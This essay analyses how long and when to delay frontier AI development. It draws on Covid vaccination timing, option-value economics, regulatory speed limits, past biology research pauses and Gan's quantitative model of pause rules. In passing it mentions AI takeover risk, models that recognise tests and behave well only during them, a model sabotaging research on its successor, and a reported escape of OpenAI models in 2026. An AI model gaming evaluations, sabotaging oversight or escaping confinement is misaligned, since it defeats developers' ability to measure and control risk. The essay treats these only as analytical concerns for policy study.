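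Better treatment can make a delay worthwhile even where vaccination fails. If doctors learn during the year to prevent a fifth of deaths, the city saves 800 people without vaccinating anyone, provided its hospitals can still treat everyone who needs care. With 95 percent vaccination coverage as well, deaths fall from 4,000 to 920.

### Why so much of the time went unused

Hong Kong had free vaccines and ten months to persuade people to take them. In a June 2021 survey, 57 percent of participants were hesitant or unwilling to be vaccinated. Yang and colleagues suggest that the success of containment, and the government's plan to continue it regardless of the vaccination rate, may have made vaccinating the old seem less urgent. Vaccination sped up once people began to die, which supports this explanation. But New Zealand also had very few cases and still vaccinated almost all its old people,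 so a successful delay need not lead to complacency.

New Zealand's Royal Commission found in 2024 that the country's "breathing room" between June 2020 and August 2021 was "not used to best effect", according to the news site The Spinoff. The commission thought the government should have used those months to plan how to end its elimination strategy and how to respond if the virus changed. The commission's second report, covered by RNZ (2026), recommends telling the public from the start that elimination is temporary.

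The delays also caused harm. Xin and colleagues had earlier estimated 1,800 excess deaths in Hong Kong in 2020 from causes other than Covid-19, perhaps because people avoided hospitals or could not get care. Chong and colleagues, who counted deaths in public hospitals, found fewer deaths than expected in the first two waves and only about 1 percent more over the two years. New Zealand's fall in deaths in 2020 also suggests that restrictions can save lives in other ways, such as by stopping influenza. The net effect on health is uncertain, but neither place could have kept such controls indefinitely without serious social and economic harm.

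Mainland China avoided a nationwide outbreak for most of another year and could observe Hong Kong's. *Assessing the feasibility of sustaining SARS-CoV-2 local containment in China* used Hong Kong's infections and deaths, broken down by age and vaccination status, to project the effects of a similar wave on the mainland. The government kept its controls until December 2022, then dropped most of them within weeks, at the start of winter. Omicron spread rapidly across the country. The number of deaths remains disputed, in part because the official count left out people who died outside hospital.

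China had gained time to vaccinate the old, stock antivirals and prepare its hospitals, and some freedom to choose the season in which it reopened. It gave up that last advantage by reopening in winter. Because the whole country reopened at nearly the same time, its regions also had little chance to learn from one another or to send doctors where they were most needed.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

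Hong Kong's Covid controls worked for two years before Omicron suddenly overcame them. A rival's release could end an AI company's delay with as little warning. A company that leaves its hardest safety work until the last month of a pause therefore risks running out of time, as a city does if it waits for an outbreak before vaccinating the old.

Learning from those who go first is less dependable with AI. A company that waits can study a limited accident caused by a rival's model, much as New Zealand benefited from trials in countries with large epidemics, but it can't learn from an accident that kills everyone. Protection against AI may also be less durable. Vaccines designed for the first strain still prevented most deaths from Omicron, but a method that controls today's AI models may fail on a more capable one.

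The biggest difference is that a vaccine's success can be measured. Researchers can give it to half the volunteers in a trial and count how many in each half fall ill. Health officials can then count how many people have received it, and they know which age groups need it most. There is no agreed test for when AI safety work is finished. Developers can count the faults they have found in a model but not those they have missed, and a model that detects a test may behave well only during that test. In December 2021, public figures showed that four-fifths of Hong Kong's oldest people were still unvaccinated. Anthropic will have no comparable figure for the remaining danger when it reviews its six-week delay in January.

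## Learning during a delay and acting on it

A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody makes the technology safer, because people may use the time to find out how dangerous it is. The calculation of the best launch date treats today's risk and its rate of decline as known, but the developers of a real AI system may not know whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is 2 percent or 60 percent.

### A test before the decision

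Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 60 percent or 2 percent, and count a good launch today as worth 1. The average risk is 31 percent, so launching now is worth 0.69. The developers could instead do more safety work, which delays the benefits and so reduces the value of a good launch by 10 percent. The work would cut a 60 percent risk to 20 percent and leave a 2 percent risk unchanged. If they do it whichever risk is the true one, the average risk falls to 11 percent, and the launch is worth 0.9 × 0.89, or 0.80.

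They could also run a test that costs 2 percent of the value and reveals for certain which kind of system they have. If the risk is 2 percent they launch, and if it is 60 they do the further work first. That plan is worth

0.98 × (½ × 0.98 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.80) = 0.83.

| Plan | Average risk at launch | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 31% | 0.69 |
| Always do the further work | 11% | 0.80 |
| Test, then choose | 11% | 0.83 |
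| Test, then launch whatever the result | 31% | 0.68 |

Testing is better than always doing the further work only because it spares the developers a ten percent loss of value when the system was safe all along. It prevents no more catastrophes. For careful developers, the test is worth running if it uses up no more than about 6 percent of the value at stake. Developers who would otherwise have launched at once gain much more from the test if they act on the result, but if they launch regardless, they lose the value it uses up and gain nothing.

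If the further work cost only 1 percent, the developers should skip the test and always do the work. They should also do this if the test is too easy to pass. Suppose the safe system always passes. If the dangerous one also passes more than about one time in five, perhaps because it recognises the test and behaves well, then always doing the work is better than testing and then choosing.

### Option value

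Option value is economists' term for the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for irreversible damage to the natural environment, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, called it the irreversibility effect. If people cannot undo a decision and expect to learn more about its consequences, they should require a larger benefit before making it than a comparison of average costs and benefits would, even if they don't mind risk.

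The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the effect with a forest example, adapted here with different numbers. A government can clear the forest for farmland now and gain a certain 200. If it keeps the forest, scientists will soon learn whether the plants contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if they do and 60 if they don't. At equal odds the average is 190, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours clearing it. But the government can also wait for the scientists' findings, then keep the forest if the plants are valuable or clear it if they aren't. Clearing it late is worth 140 in total, so this plan is worth 230 on average. The option value is 30, the difference between the value of waiting and the 200 from clearing now, which is the better of the two immediate decisions.

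If the scientists had no prospect of finding out, the option value would be zero. In practice it can also be small. The OECD cites research on Costa Rican forests in which option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

Launching superintelligence is like clearing the forest, because it could lead to an AI takeover that nobody could reverse. Waiting also has irreversible effects, because people who die during the delay cannot benefit from a later launch. In climate policy, too, governments that put off cutting emissions may avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet keeps warming while they wait. So irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to delay, and one has to compare what each choice would make permanent.

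Arrow and Fisher's result covers all-or-nothing decisions. When people can choose how much to commit, some theorists have found cases in which the prospect of learning more is a reason to commit more at first. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the true exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. But their models leave out the possibility that people can learn about a technology only by using it, which would be a reason to commit early.

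### Bostrom's repeated tests

Nobody has a perfect test for AI systems, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a model in which developers repeat poor tests as they work. When the system first becomes available, its risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The developers consider all seven equally likely, so their initial estimate is 50 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly in the early months and slowly later. Each time this work removes another 20 percent of the remaining risk, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

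After each result, the developers give more weight to the starting levels that made the result likely. The table shows how their estimate changes under these assumptions.

| Time of estimate | No tests | Every test passed | Every test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the first test | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| After the second | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| After the third | 26% | 9% | 47% |

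By the third test, safety work has removed nearly half of the risk, but developers whose system fails all three tests still estimate the risk to be almost as high as it was at the start. If the system passes all three, their estimate is about a third of what it would be without tests. A launch date fixed in advance would be too late for developers whose system passes and too early for those whose system fails. Bostrom therefore looks for the best policy, a rule that gives a decision for every possible series of results. Under this policy, developers whose system began fairly safe typically launch within a year or two, and those whose system began very dangerous tend to wait longer.

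In this model, testing raises the expected value only a little. Bostrom attributes this partly to the tests being infrequent and insensitive. They are good at exposing terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Real tests might help more, because researchers would also learn what to fix.

The model may overestimate how much developers learn from repeated tests. It treats each result as independent evidence, but a system might pass every test for the same bad reason, such as a blind spot that all the tests share. The developers would then learn little more from three passes than from one.

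### Gradual adoption

A society can also learn while it adopts a technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If the chance starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes an average of 20 years to arrive, the chance falls to about 13 percent after ten years without a disaster and 8 percent after twenty.

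In this model, the industries where a disaster would do the least harm should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. The economists give an example in which half of the adopting industries would get stuck, and the yearly harm in each would be one to five times what it produces. In that example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

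A better technology should spread more slowly because its power to do harm grows as fast as its power to do good, so getting stuck with it becomes worse. Postponing it by a few years also gives up only a small part of a benefit that will keep growing for a very long time. In industries where the harm would be smaller than the output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they would bear only part of the harm. The early adopters may also be in the wrong industries. For example, a social media platform could profit from disinformation that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by letting low-risk industries adopt the technology freely while keeping it out of high-risk ones until a set date.

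### Harms that appear only in use

The delays of 40 to 60 years depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and shows how the advice changes if people have to learn by doing.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years but has a 40 percent chance of also doing 3 units of harm a year. On average it loses 0.2 a year, so a regulator who expects to learn nothing should ban it. But suppose a year of full use would reveal whether it is harmful, and people could then stop if it was. Trying the technology would lose 0.2 on average in the first year and gain 0.6 in the second, because people would continue only if it was harmless. Even a regulator who is pessimistic about the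 technology should then allow it to find out. If a laboratory could discover the harm just as well, the regulator would not have this reason to allow it early.

If people cannot stop using the technology once they have started, a partial trial may be best. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing the harm equals the share of possible use that the regulator permits. With the same benefit and harm as before, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent should permit full use if nothing can be learned from it, but should start at about 58 percent of possible use if use is informative. At a 35 percent chance of harm, the regulator should ban the technology if there is no learning, but start at about 46 percent if there is.

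Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Some of these depend on how millions of people change their behaviour, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. For example, an AI tool might discourage students at first and later give them better ways to learn. The difficulty of studying such effects before release is a strong argument against a long delay when society can survive and correct the harm, but it does not justify launching a system that might kill everyone. Between these extremes, people may learn from weaker systems about faults that stronger ones share, while the harm is still tolerable.

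### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Some side effects become visible only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so regulators may need to both allow its use and wait to learn about them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) account for both needs in *Technology Speed Limits*. They ask what rule a regulator should set for a company that may know more about the technology than the regulator does, and that stands to gain more from success or lose less from failure than society does.

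Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might permit a medical AI in 100 hospitals this year and 1,000 next year, but hold the number at 100 if doctors report serious mistakes. The company may go more slowly without penalty.

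This works because the company is keener on expansion than everyone else. If it stops at 50 hospitals, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator does at least as well on average as it would by steering the technology using only its own information, however much the company knows, and no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to abandon a rule may plan for that. The guarantee still depends on how much the regulator knows, and the model contains no rival company or country that can ignore the speed limit.

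A regulator may also have to decide whether to release a single AI system. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator would release or withdraw the system based on the evidence. They find that taxing the harm does not achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes.

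### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

Biologists have more than once stopped their own research to find out how dangerous it was. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

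In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to hold off on certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the organisms from spreading. Researchers seem to have complied.

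The pause ended after seven months, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They had hardly any new measurements of the danger. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous for the facilities of the time. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules along these lines.

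Researchers got better evidence after the pause. In a maximum-security laboratory, NIH scientists ran one of the experiments that people had feared. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules for most experiments over the next few years.

The hazard turned out to be small, so the pause probably prevented no disaster. It was still sensible given what biologists knew in 1974, and it delayed their work by only a few months. They used the time to agree on safeguards that let them learn by doing, and the rules that followed worked much like an adaptive speed limit. But biologists could try the experiment safely on mice in a sealed building, and nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent for an AI system that is cleverer than its guards.

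### The gain-of-function pause, 2014–17

In this dispute, gain-of-function research means experiments that make a virus more contagious or more deadly. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters thought such work would help them recognise dangerous viruses in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Their case grew stronger in 2014 after several accidents at US government laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax.

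That October, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. It wanted time to assess the risks and benefits and write a policy. Experts disagreed about the risks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleague Tom Inglesby put the chance that a year of such work in one laboratory would cause a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, thought it was lower by many orders of magnitude.

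NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to write an analysis, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. The analysts could compare the dangers of different experiments, but they had too little data on laboratory accidents and human error to say with any confidence how likely a pandemic was. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was worrying enough to need extra oversight.

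NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, because the US health department had adopted a procedure for reviewing experiments likely to create a potential pandemic virus before funding them. The government had never specified a level of danger that would rule the research out, so even a much better estimate of the danger might not have settled whether to allow it.

The pause halted about 20 projects, but NIH soon let roughly half of them continue. Stopping the rest reduced the chance of an accident in the meantime but did little to provide the missing knowledge. Better records of laboratory accidents would have helped more, and the government could have required them without stopping any research. When the government again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, experts still disagreed about how likely such work was to start a pandemic.

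## The best moment for a delay and the rule that sets it

A country with a lead of about a year over its rivals has time for one long delay at most, so the timing matters. It could pause while its AI models are still fairly weak, or wait until they are stronger, more dangerous and perhaps more useful to study. The waiting rule derived earlier can't be used to choose between these options, because it treats all the danger as coming from a single launch. Gan models the danger as spread over many months of development, and so can compare different starting dates for the delay.

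### The last eighteen months

Gan follows a single company from the day AI can do all its software engineering, a milestone forecasters call the Automated Coder, to the day AI beats the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company doubles its computing power every six months and uses 45 percent of it for serving customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

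Capability research gets faster as computing power grows and as better models do more of the work. By the end it runs 28 times as fast as at the start, so the company makes the second half of its progress in the last three months. Three-quarters of the danger also comes in those three months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model. The hazard rate at any moment is

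(h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of the model in use, k is the step hazard of each unit of progress, and speed is how quickly capability is rising. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both kinds of hazard.

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research with the usual 5 percent of the company's computing power adds 0.0861 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Devoting all the computing power to safety would be a 20-fold increase but would speed up learning only 2.7 times, because Gan assumes diminishing returns and assumes that half the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power.

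Gan worked backwards to the 8.3 percent from two numbers in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 list of proposals for regulation. The group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and at about 40 percent if the government enforces a limit on each company's risk. Both numbers are judgments rather than measurements, and the group offers them "for the sake of example". Gan then assumes that a year's pause at the start would also lower the chance to 40 percent. Other estimates are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes.

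### What a month of waiting is worth

Suppose the company stops improving its models for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. Its safety researchers keep working and its latest model stays in use. Let m be the knowledge they gain in the month, and let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead. The new knowledge removes about a fraction m of A, so it saves m × A. Step hazard stops during the pause, but the model in use still poses a danger, w, for one more month. The value of the month, measured in cumulative hazard, is therefore

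v = m × A − w.

A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and at the start all of it lies ahead. The first models are not very dangerous, so w is only about 0.0024. This gives

v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 ≈ 0.117.

A twelve-month pause is worth only about 7.5 times as much as a one-month pause, because each month of learning leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. The twelve-month pause lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk. This matches the AI Futures Project's number, but the match isn't evidence for the model, since Gan chose the productivity of research to produce it.

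The next table applies Gan's formulas to later starting dates. Without a pause, the total risk is 75 percent.

| Month when the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of waiting a month (w) | Value of a month (v) | Total risk with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
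| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

Waiting six months before pausing reduces the pause's value only slightly, because the company has made only a tenth of its progress by then. The value falls quickly after the first year and turns negative at month 15.9. From then on, the model in use is so dangerous, and so little development remains to protect, that another month of exposure to it does more harm than another month of ordinary safety research does good.

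The date when pausing stops being worthwhile depends on how the company uses the computing power freed from capability research. If it moves that power to safety, researchers learn about twice as fast, a month at the start is worth 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, learning drops to half the usual speed and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

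Late pauses do badly in this calculation largely because the newest model stays in use. If the company could withdraw that model and still learn as much, w would be close to zero, and a month's pause at month 17 would be worth about 0.057, half the value of the same pause at the start. Whether a late pause helps may therefore depend on whether the company also withdraws its most dangerous model. It may be reluctant to do so if that model does most of its research.

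### The case for waiting until the real system exists

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favours hurrying at first and pausing late, because Bostrom expects safety research to go much better once researchers have the system they are worried about. Until then, they can study only weaker predecessors, and he expects moderate progress (Phase 1). Once they have the system, they can test it under restraint and use it as an assistant. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months (Phase 2a), fast progress for about a year (2b), roughly the Phase 1 pace for several years (2c), and then very slow progress (2d).

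Given this pattern, the best plan for a wide range of risks is to pause for some months or a few years as soon as the system is ready. It can even help to speed up development beforehand. In one of Bostrom's cases, the system would arrive in five years by default, and the best launch date is 1.3 years from now. Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

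Bostrom also gives practical reasons. He expects company leaders and governments to have more control over a pause at the end than over how long it takes to get there, which depends on technical difficulty and fierce competition. A pause too early may look pointless, and people may then refuse another when it would do more good.

Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because they make different assumptions about where the dangerous system is during the pause. Bostrom assumes it is in a laboratory and has not been released, so the main harm of waiting is that people go on dying of ordinary causes. Gan assumes the latest model is already in use and might act against its developers at any time. Bostrom's assumption requires secure confinement, and the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is evidence against relying on that. Bostrom also suggests that the world may become more dangerous around the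 time such systems appear, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons, and he treats this as a reason to keep the pause short.

The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowing to come late. Each month gained is worth more then, because moving too fast is riskier with stronger models and those models can do more of the safety research. But the group is confident that strong restraint should begin around the Automated Coder milestone, which is month 0 in Gan's scenario. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to begin immediately.

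They also warn that a government that plans to wait may never act. It might change its mind, or people might not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones. Starting earlier would give regulators practice, but it might use up some of the American lead.

### When a later pause does more good

Gan derives an exact condition for preferring a later pause to an earlier one of the same length. The later pause must provide enough extra protection afterwards to offset the protection lost in the meantime and any increase in the danger during a pause. It could do so if research on stronger models is more productive, or if lessons from weak models stop working on strong ones, because knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date.

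The table shows how these two possibilities affect a twelve-month pause in which the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
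| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Only rising productivity and fading knowledge together move the best date by much, to month 9.2. Even then, a pause at the start lowers the risk by 45 percentage points, and waiting for the best moment lowers it by only three more. Giving up a pause now for a better-timed one therefore makes sense only if the later pause is at least 94 percent certain to happen, and few political promises are that reliable.

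The start time matters somewhat more if development is slower. When Gan extends the 18 months to 36, the best time to start the delay in the last case is month 26, and starting then instead of at month 0 lowers the risk from 31 to 25 percent.

If research productivity triples and no knowledge fades, a year-long pause should start at once, but by Gan's formulas a pause of a few weeks does the most good at about month 11. A year of research at the start removes nearly nine-tenths of the later hazard, so waiting for research to become more productive would help little. A few weeks of research leave most of the hazard in place at any date, so a short pause does more good when research is more productive. The gain from waiting is only about a tenth of what the short pause achieves, so a company planning a six-week delay has no strong reason to save it for later.

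Bostrom's burst of progress could be far larger than a tripling. Suppose no early knowledge faded. A month's pause at month 15 would then be worth as much as one at the start if safety research had become 1.9 times as productive by that point. At month 17, research would have to be more than five times as productive. An improvement that large seems possible if a powerful model can do most of the research, but much less likely if people still have to understand and check every result. Before they have to choose when to pause, researchers could learn something about this by recording how much each new generation of models speeds up their work and how many of their older safety methods still work on the new models.

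### Slowing down without learning

If nobody learns anything during a slowdown, people simply live with each dangerous model for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this point into a general argument against slowing technology down. It begins with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so moving through every level twice as fast would halve the cumulative hazard.

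This helps only if technology eventually becomes very safe. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so hurrying does not make it more likely. A catastrophe is also certain if technology stops advancing for good at a level that still carries some hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The immediate danger might fall, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

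They also give an economic reason to expect safer technology. As in Jones's models, richer people will give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard can rise for a while and then fall, even if every new invention is dangerous in itself. In a revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

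The argument applies to speeding up everything together, including the work that makes technology safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time regardless of technology. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls over time as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, safety improves too slowly to offset it, so the total hazard is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

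AI safety research resembles x to the extent that people can do it with today's models. The argument for speed does not directly apply to a company that halts capability research but keeps its safety staff at work, because only part of its research slows down. The argument is much stronger against a general slowdown in which safety research also stops, or in which researchers can learn nothing useful until they have better models.

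Step hazard gives no such reason to hurry. If taking the steps closer together makes each one riskier, perhaps because nobody has time to study the results, slowing down lowers the total risk.

Gan tests the extreme case, in which safety research achieves nothing. Limiting capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 in this case raises the risk from 75 to about 80 percent, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by nearly five points, but only because Gan assumes that the company catches up afterward and moves quickly through the dangerous levels.

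### Four rules for slowing down

A government can't give a company new orders every month, so in practice it would choose a rule, and the rule would determine when the delay comes. The AI Futures Project proposes four options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group considers this a stopgap until better measures are ready.

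Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish whatever they did with the safety share. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be giving the results to its competitors. But companies might protect their best methods by keeping them out of this research, which would make it less relevant to their real models. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the arrangement works.

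Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect if AI improved slowly, but a large effect if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. People who doubt that such rapid improvement is coming would have little reason to object. The rule would also postpone the moment when a model is capable enough to sabotage the research that produces its successor.

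The AI Futures Project prefers a monthly limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below, say, 1 percent a month. The group calls this limit enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

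A limit on risk gives companies a reason to do anything that makes their models safer. They could withdraw a model that had deceived them, pay for more monitoring, or choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. But the limit works only as well as the assessors estimate risk. Companies would press them for lower numbers, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of computing power is much harder to abuse, because people can check whether a company has obeyed it.

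Gan compares versions of these rules, adjusting each so that it delays development by at most a year. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 percent risk, depending on how productive safety research is. A negative number means the rule adds risk.

| Rule | Half as productive as assumed | As productive as assumed | Productivity triples by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 34.7 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
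| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 35.0 | 54.8 | 55.3 |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 8.2 | 12.3 | 13.4 |
| Monthly limit on risk | −20.8 | 10.5 | 65.0 |
| Older models for AI research | −6.4 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 14.9 | 29.1 | 35.9 |

A year's pause lowers the risk by 55 points if the company spends the year on safety research, but by only 12 if it spends the year serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety without any delay lowers the risk by more than twice as much as a pause spent serving customers. On Gan's assumptions, then, much of the benefit that people expect from a pause comes from the research rather than the delay.

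The monthly limit does surprisingly badly in the main scenario because it changes nothing until month 13, when the hazard first reaches the limit. The company then has to slow down with a dangerous model in use and little extra safety knowledge. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, slowing late helps, and the limit becomes the best rule in the table. So the AI Futures Project's preference for late slowing is reasonable if stronger models greatly improve safety research, but risky otherwise.

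The AI Futures Project estimated a 40 percent risk under a monthly limit, but Gan inconsistently used that number for a year-long pause at the start. In the resulting scenario, the monthly limit leaves a risk of 64.5 percent. Gan's version of the limit may be too pessimistic, because the company complies only by slowing down and moving the freed computing power to safety research. It doesn't withdraw models, choose safer designs or prepare early for a limit it knows is coming. The table supports doing safety research early more strongly than it counts against limits on risk.

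The negative numbers also depend on how Gan treats weak research. The table keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent in every column. If the models were instead equally dangerous in every case, halving the productivity of research would raise the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The monthly limit would then lower it to 88.1 percent, but it would delay development by almost 33 months, far longer than the year the lead allows.

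Rules that fix shares of computing power make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. With a limit on risk, the risk is predictable but the dates are not, because the company has to wait for as long as the research takes. Predictable dates may be more important to a government worried about a rival. Gan tries ten versions of the safety technology and finds one fixed division of computing power that lowers the total risk in all of them. It gives about 8 percent to capability research, 50 percent to safety and 42 percent to customers, and it never delays development by more than 11.5 months. But the hazard peaks at 0.42 a month, equivalent to a 34 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month, and no government could present that to voters as a safe limit.

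### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no rival will overtake the country's AI companies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of Chinese progress comes from imitating American models and using American methods. Gan therefore sets a deadline, so that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies.

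Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve this hazard 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, and that research was as productive as Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12). If research were only 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), the reduction would take all 30 months. At any lower productivity, no plan could fulfill both promises. At 57 percent productivity, a month of safety research at the usual share removes about 4.8 percent of later hazard, compared with 8.3 percent in the main scenario.

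Besides passing that test, the company has to spend some computing power on developing its models. Gan finds a plan that lets the company keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value, so that a month of research removes about 5.8 percent. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then develops its models at the original pace, one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

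This plan needs productivity of 69 percent rather than 57 partly because of that eighth, but mostly because of the step hazard. The step hazard returns when development resumes and doubles the danger of the final stage, so researchers have to halve the danger once more. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent, another plan might work, but nobody has found one.

If the true productivity is exactly 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the risk would be 77 percent, so most of the protection comes from doing the research before the dangerous models exist.

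The plan gives customers nothing for 30 months. Gan calculates that they lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services, which seems modest only because far more computing power and better models make the later years so valuable. Gan also assumes that the company's computing power doubles every six months throughout, but it is hard to see who would pay for that while the company had nothing to sell. The AI Futures Project reserves 70 percent of computing power for customers partly so that companies can keep earning money.

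Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the services customers must give up for the government to keep its promises. If the government could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of research at the start would be enough. Customers would then receive 39 percent of the computing power during development. They would lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, but still about half over the first two. If the government can't rule out a productivity close to zero, it can't honestly make both promises, however much service customers give up.

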